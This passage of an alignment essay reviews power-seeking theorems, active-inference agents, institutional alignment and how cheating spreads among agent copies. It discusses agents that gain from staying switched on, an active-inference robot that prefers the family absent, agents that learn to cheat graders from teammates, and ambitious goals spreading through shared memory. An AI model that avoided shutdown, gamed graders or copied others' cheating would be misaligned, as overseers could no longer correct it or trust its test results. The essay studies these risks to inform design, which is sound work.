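The proof assumes a finite environment with suitable symmetries, and an agent that sees the full state and follows the best policy. It also counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, whereas designers choose rewards deliberately and can make being switched off the best outcome, at least in a simple environment. Later work by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the result to some agents that don't follow the best policy, but it still doesn't show what a particular training process will produce. Turner's argument that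 agents needn't want reward is another reason to apply the result cautiously, since an agent that has learned a few useful habits may never consider which options lead to the most reward.

The theorem gives designers a reason to limit what an agent can reach. Whatever its reward, a kitchen robot that can't leave the kitchen, copy its software or spend money gains much less from staying switched on than one that can.

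### Building agents on active inference

*Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*, a white paper by Friston and colleagues first released in 2022, proposes building AI on active inference instead of starting from reward. People and machines would form networks in which each maintains a model of the world and shares its beliefs. The agents would develop in stages, from responding to the world, to planning, to understanding other points of view, and finally to sharing intelligence with others.

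They expect several benefits for safety. An agent with an explicit model can keep track of what it doesn't know, and people can inspect its beliefs and preferences separately. An agent that can take another's point of view may also cooperate more easily. The AXIOM agent of 2025 shows that inspection is possible on a small scale, since its model of a video game consists of recognisable objects and movements.

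Bo Wen's *The Missing Reward* (2025) argues for active inference as an answer to Silver and Sutton's era of experience. Agents that learn from experience need less human data, but people still have to design their rewards, and Wen doubts that people can keep doing so as agents take on more tasks. He suggests replacing those rewards with a drive to minimise free energy and using a language model as the agent's model of the world. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar case for robots.

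But the kitchen robot has the same problem with preferences as it does with rewards. Suppose its designer gives a clean kitchen a preferred probability of 0.9 and a dirty one 0.1. A clean kitchen then has a surprise of 0.15 bits, and a dirty one 3.32 bits. If the kitchen is clean 60% of the time when the family is at home, the average surprise is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 3.32 = 1.42 bits per step. In an empty house, where the kitchen is always clean, it is 0.15 bits. Lower is better, so the robot prefers the empty house by 1.27 bits per step.

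The information term in expected free energy could change this, but only if the robot learned at least 1.27 bits more per step from watching the family than from watching an empty house. The robot would then keep the family around as a source of information, but would still have no reason to care how they were. A designer could add a preference for the family being well, but would then have to specify "well", just as a reward designer would.

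A more promising version treats what people want as a hidden state that the agent must infer. A robot that doesn't know whether the family wants a spotless kitchen or a relaxed evening has a reason to ask. *Possible principles for aligned structure learning agents* (2024), by Da Costa and colleagues, proposes agents that learn a model of the world that includes other agents' preferences. Learning preferences doesn't require active inference, though. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described reward-maximising robots that are unsure what a person wants and learn it from that person's behaviour.

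It also makes the robot's safety depend on its model being right. A robot that becomes confident too early will stop asking, whichever theory it is built on. The claim that people can inspect the robot's beliefs is strongest for small models whose parts have clear meanings. If a large language model serves as the world model, as Wen suggests, the robot's beliefs will be about as hard to read as any other language model's.

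### Institutions for AI agents

If intelligence comes from many interacting agents, designers would focus on the rules for how those agents interact. Evans and colleagues compare RL from human feedback, in which a model learns from people's judgements of its answers, to a parent correcting a child. They doubt that this can work for billions of agents and propose institutional alignment instead.

In a courtroom, the judge, the attorneys and the jury each have a role that doesn't depend on who fills it. Evans and colleagues want similar roles and norms for AI agents, with people filling some of the roles. The AI systems would limit each other's power. A labour department's AI might check a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination, while a court's AI checked whether the government's own risk assessments met constitutional standards.

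This is sensible for problems that no single agent causes, such as an overfished lake. It's less convincing as an alternative to aligning individual agents. A courtroom works partly because the people in it are independent and have something to lose. If one model plays the judge, both attorneys and the jury, it may make the same mistake in every role, and it's unclear what would count as a penalty for the model. Whether an auditor reports what it finds also depends on its own training.

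In a 2022 experiment on how agents learn norms, Leibo, Raphael Köster and others had RL agents gather berries in a simulated world where one kind was poisonous. The poison acted after a delay, so an agent had difficulty learning from its own mistakes. Some groups had a rule against eating that berry, and agents could punish those who broke it. The agents learned to enforce and follow the rule better when their group also had a pointless rule against a harmless berry, because this gave them more practice at punishing.

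The experiment shows that simple rewards can produce agents that follow and enforce norms. It also supports the claim that a group can solve a problem its members struggle to solve alone. But the experimenters chose the rules and rewarded agents for punishing offenders correctly, so the agents didn't create the institution themselves. And an agent that punishes whatever its group forbids will enforce a harmful rule as readily as a useful one.

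In *A Theory of Appropriateness with Applications to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Leibo and colleagues argue that much of what people do depends on what is appropriate for their role and situation. For example, a joke that suits a party may not suit a funeral. They want AI systems to learn these differences instead of applying one set of values everywhere. This would make a system more useful in different communities, though developers would still need to set some limits that no community could change.

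### When bad habits spread between agents

Bad norms could also spread. If a reward-seeking agent sees a teammate cheat successfully, it learns what the grader accepts and may cheat too.

This would be a serious problem for anyone who tests agents one at a time. Suppose an agent working alone cheats on 1% of tasks. A test of 50 tasks will probably detect no cheating, but if 250 copies each work on one task independently, there is a 92% chance that at least one will cheat. Its neighbours may then imitate it, even though each would probably have passed the test.

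Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* raises the more speculative possibility that an ambitious goal could arise in one copy of a model and spread to others through shared memory or messages. The goal might arise by chance or because someone gave that copy an unusually ambitious task, and it might need to arise only once.

Institutions for AI agents would therefore have to stop bad habits from spreading as well as detect them. Agents could punish offenders, as the berry gatherers did. Developers could also hide each agent's work from the others until a grader has checked it, although this would delay the spread of good ideas too. Developers could compare these arrangements by planting one cheating agent in a group under each and counting how many others start to cheat.
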